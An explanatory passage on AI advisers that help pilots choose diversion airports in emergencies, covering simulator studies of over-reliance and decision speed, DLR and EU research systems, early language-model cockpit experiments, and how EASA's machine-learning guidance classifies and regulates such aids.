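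Pilots may also overrate a recommendation that agrees with them. The system and the pilot used the same table, so their errors were not independent. Some pilots edited the system's criteria to make its advice match their own choice, and those who succeeded took the match as confirmation. By the odds rule, such a match is almost no evidence for the choice, because the pilot would have kept adjusting the criteria until the advice matched. A failure to get a match is more informative. One pilot considered the decision further because he couldn't get the system to favour his airport.

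One remedy for over-reliance is to withhold the AI's recommendation until the pilot has chosen an airport. A pilot in the study compared this to a captain who withholds his opinion so that the first officer can form an independent one. In earlier experiments that Zhang and colleagues review, making people decide first reduced over-reliance on the system, but they disliked it. Deciding first also leaves people without support during the hardest part of the work.

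Continuous support avoids this problem by letting pilots prepare in cruise, but their preparation doesn't always fit the emergency. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had flown farther along its route. Before the Hamburg closure, most had planned for an urgent landing, not a closed destination.

### Faster decisions and better-liked ones

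The evidence that advice saves time is stronger than the evidence about choices, but it comes mainly from one scenario. After the engine failure, pilots decided faster than the baseline group by an average of 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 with continuous support and 119 with both. The 85-second difference was not significant at the 5% level.

In the heart-attack scenario, pilots with the combined version were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this difference also fell short of that level. The baseline group was about as fast as the groups with only one kind of support, because most pilots simply checked the nearest airport. In the Hamburg scenario, where nobody was in a hurry, the times didn't differ measurably.

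Pilots given only recommendations were never significantly faster than pilots with continuous support, probably because they spent the time saved on checking the advice. But the comparison slightly favours continuous support, because timing started only when a pilot opened the table or switched it to emergency mode, and pilots with continuous support could study the table before then. Moving work into cruise is useful because pilots have more time then, but it does not necessarily reduce the total.

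Choosing a good airport also matters more than choosing quickly when the airports are far apart. For the passenger with a heart attack, the faster decision saved 82 seconds, much less than the ten-minute difference between Casablanca and Faro.

When asked what helped most, 30 of the 32 pilots named the quick overview of information, which the baseline version also provided. No group worked with today's separate tools, so the study can't show how much the overview improves on them. Seventeen pilots liked or wanted the recommendations, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful.

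All the pilots accepted the coloured hints in general, although some objected to particular ones. But the hints also made Berlin look worse than it was, so pilots' acceptance of an aid is a poor guide to whether it improves their decisions. Pilots can more easily resist a recommendation they find pushy than a red cell that draws their attention.

Few pilots asked how the system calculated its advice, but far more (17) wanted to know what its figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach or the fuel figure included the final reserve. As with displays that show an alert's reasoning, an explanation is useful when it shows the pilot what the system's information does not include.

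### German and European advisers

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has built several systems that advise pilots on where to divert. In *DLR Project NICo*, González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues (2025) tested one of them with seven two-pilot crews in a full-motion A320 simulator. In the simulated flight, the flaps stuck shortly after take-off, which increased fuel consumption and the runway length needed for landing. Bad weather also affected several airports.

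The app ranked airports by distance, fuel on arrival, spare runway length and crosswind. It used a method called TOPSIS, which compares each option with an imaginary best airport and an imaginary worst one. These combine the best and worst values found among the candidates. The score is the distance from the worst divided by the sum of the distances from the worst and the best. In this simplified example with invented numbers, 1 is the best value on a criterion and 0 the worst:

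| Airport | Distance | Fuel | Runway | Crosswind | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 |

Airport A ranks first despite having the worst crosswind, because its strengths on the other criteria make up for it. If the pilot doubles the weight on crosswind, A's score falls to 0.46 and B ranks first. The DLR app gave the four criteria equal weight but let pilots change the weights. A pilot who doesn't know that good values can offset a bad one could assume the top-ranked airport has no serious drawback.

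All the pilots found the app intuitive, and many called its features useful. The 12 who completed a workload questionnaire rated their workload at 7.4 out of 100 on average. González Cabeza and colleagues conclude that the app lowers workload, but no crew flew the scenario without it, and the malfunction was not urgent. They don't report which airports the crews chose or how long the crews took.

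DLR's Intelligent Pilot Advisory System (IPAS) is a separate research project on AI in the cockpit. Djartov and Würfel (2025) report that pilots found it helpful. Ternus (2024) tested the usability of a version that also monitors the route and destination during normal flight, using 18 pilots in an A320 simulator. This version resembles continuous support, except that it also gives recommendations.

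Another DLR project, Hawkeye, goes further. According to DLR, it analyses up to 15 factors per airport and always displays the three best airports. Pilots could use it to prepare in cruise, but they would see its recommendations before forming their own plan. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their combined version by not showing the ranking until an emergency occurred.

The European Union's HAIKU project set out to build prototype digital assistants for airline pilots, controllers and others, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database. One of its cockpit assistants is for changing route or choosing another airport because of weather. In a related study, *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* (2024), six pilots judged three types of rerouting assistance by talking through their use and answering questions about trust and usability. Such feedback can help improve a design but can't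 show whether the assistance leads pilots to choose better airports.

An older European project, HARVIS, which was publishing by 2019, used deep learning for its rerouting assistant. Eight professional pilots tried it in an A320 simulator. They liked the concept, but *HARVIS* reports that the interface still needed work before it would reduce workload.

Some of this research has involved real aircraft. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes four flights in May 2025 with four test pilots in a light aircraft, including simulated emergencies. A trial this small can show that the system works in the air, but not whether it makes emergencies safer.

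### Language models in the cockpit

Researchers have also begun to test large language models as cockpit advisers. *LeRAAT* (2025) connected one to the X-Plane flight simulator and explored with professional pilots whether the model's recommendations were relevant. The paper describes its findings as preliminary.

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) ran a controlled experiment with eight pilots in a virtual-reality cockpit. Each pilot worked through checklists with no guidance beyond error correction, with guidance in a randomly chosen form, and with guidance in a form chosen by a language model. The pilots finished faster when the model chose the form. But the instructions came from a fixed script, and the model only adjusted how the pilot received them, so the result provides little evidence about whether a language model could recommend an airport.

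*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests language models on emergency procedures without human pilots. The model plays the pilot monitoring, who watches the aircraft's systems and operates switches while the other pilot flies. A software cockpit responds to each action and records the sequence of actions and the final state. Such a test can show that a model carries out a procedure wrongly, but not whether a pilot would catch the mistake or would have done better alone.

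### What it would take to measure safety

None of these results measures safety. The pilots in Zhang and colleagues' experiment named an airport but did not have to fly there. The scenario was designed so that Hanover was the wrong choice, but whether choosing it would have led to anything worse than a delay would have depended on fuel and how the controllers handled the traffic.

A better study could have crews fly on to a landing, then record the fuel left, the spare runway and, for a sick passenger, the time to reach a hospital. It would also need many more pilots than the eight Zhang and colleagues had, though they found professional pilots expensive and hard to recruit. If, for example, 1 pilot in 8 chooses badly without an aid and the aid halves that rate, researchers would need about 340 pilots in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% level.

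### How EASA classifies these aids

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning sorts AI systems by how much of a decision they take over:

| Level | What the system does | The human's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps to choose between options | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the human's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial |
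| 3A | Decides and acts, with human override when safety requires it | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no human involved | None |

EASA lists an assistant that provides the best diversion option as an example of Level 1B. The scheme covers only systems that contain a machine-learning model, so it would exclude Zhang and colleagues' formula and DLR's TOPSIS ranking. If a learned model produced the same displays, the recommendations would fall under 1B and the coloured hints probably under 1A.

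That boundary matters because EASA expects a 1A system to have no impact on how the pilot works, and asks for no explanations beyond what existing design rules require. The Hamburg scenario gives some reason to doubt that expectation. Half the pilots who were given only hints chose Hanover, and some said the colours had influenced them, so a hint can steer a decision even when it doesn't recommend anything.

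For a 1B system, developers should describe who will use it, what training they will have, and how the work is divided, including when the system performs badly. They should involve pilots in its design, testing and approval. Its explanations should be clear, relevant and timely, and it should record enough data for investigators to reconstruct how it and the crew interacted before an accident. EASA will not initially accept machine-learning components at the two highest assurance levels, which apply to the most safety-critical functions.

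Developers must also measure how well the machine-learning component performs, and detect inputs outside the conditions it was designed for. Neither step would have caught the problem at Hanover, because every input was normal and the ranking was correct by its own criteria, but traffic was not among the inputs. The mistake appears only when someone tests the pilot and the system together.

Such a test could fit within EASA's existing flight-deck rules, which require designs that limit crew errors and help crews manage those that occur. A developer could give pilots scenarios in which the system lacks an important factor, and compare their choices with and without the system. In a 2026 paper for ICAO, EASA says that putting a human in the loop is not enough, and calls for the human to have a workable role that includes training, override and recovery.

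The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications, which it presents as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to each area of aviation. The first proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 but leaves generative AI for later, according to *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* (Avionics and Testing Innovations). It would therefore not yet cover a language-model adviser.

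EASA (2026) has also proposed a new edition of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August 2026. The new edition would add Level 3 and more techniques, including symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge instead of learning from data. The guidance could then cover some hand-built airport rankings, depending on what EASA counts as symbolic AI.
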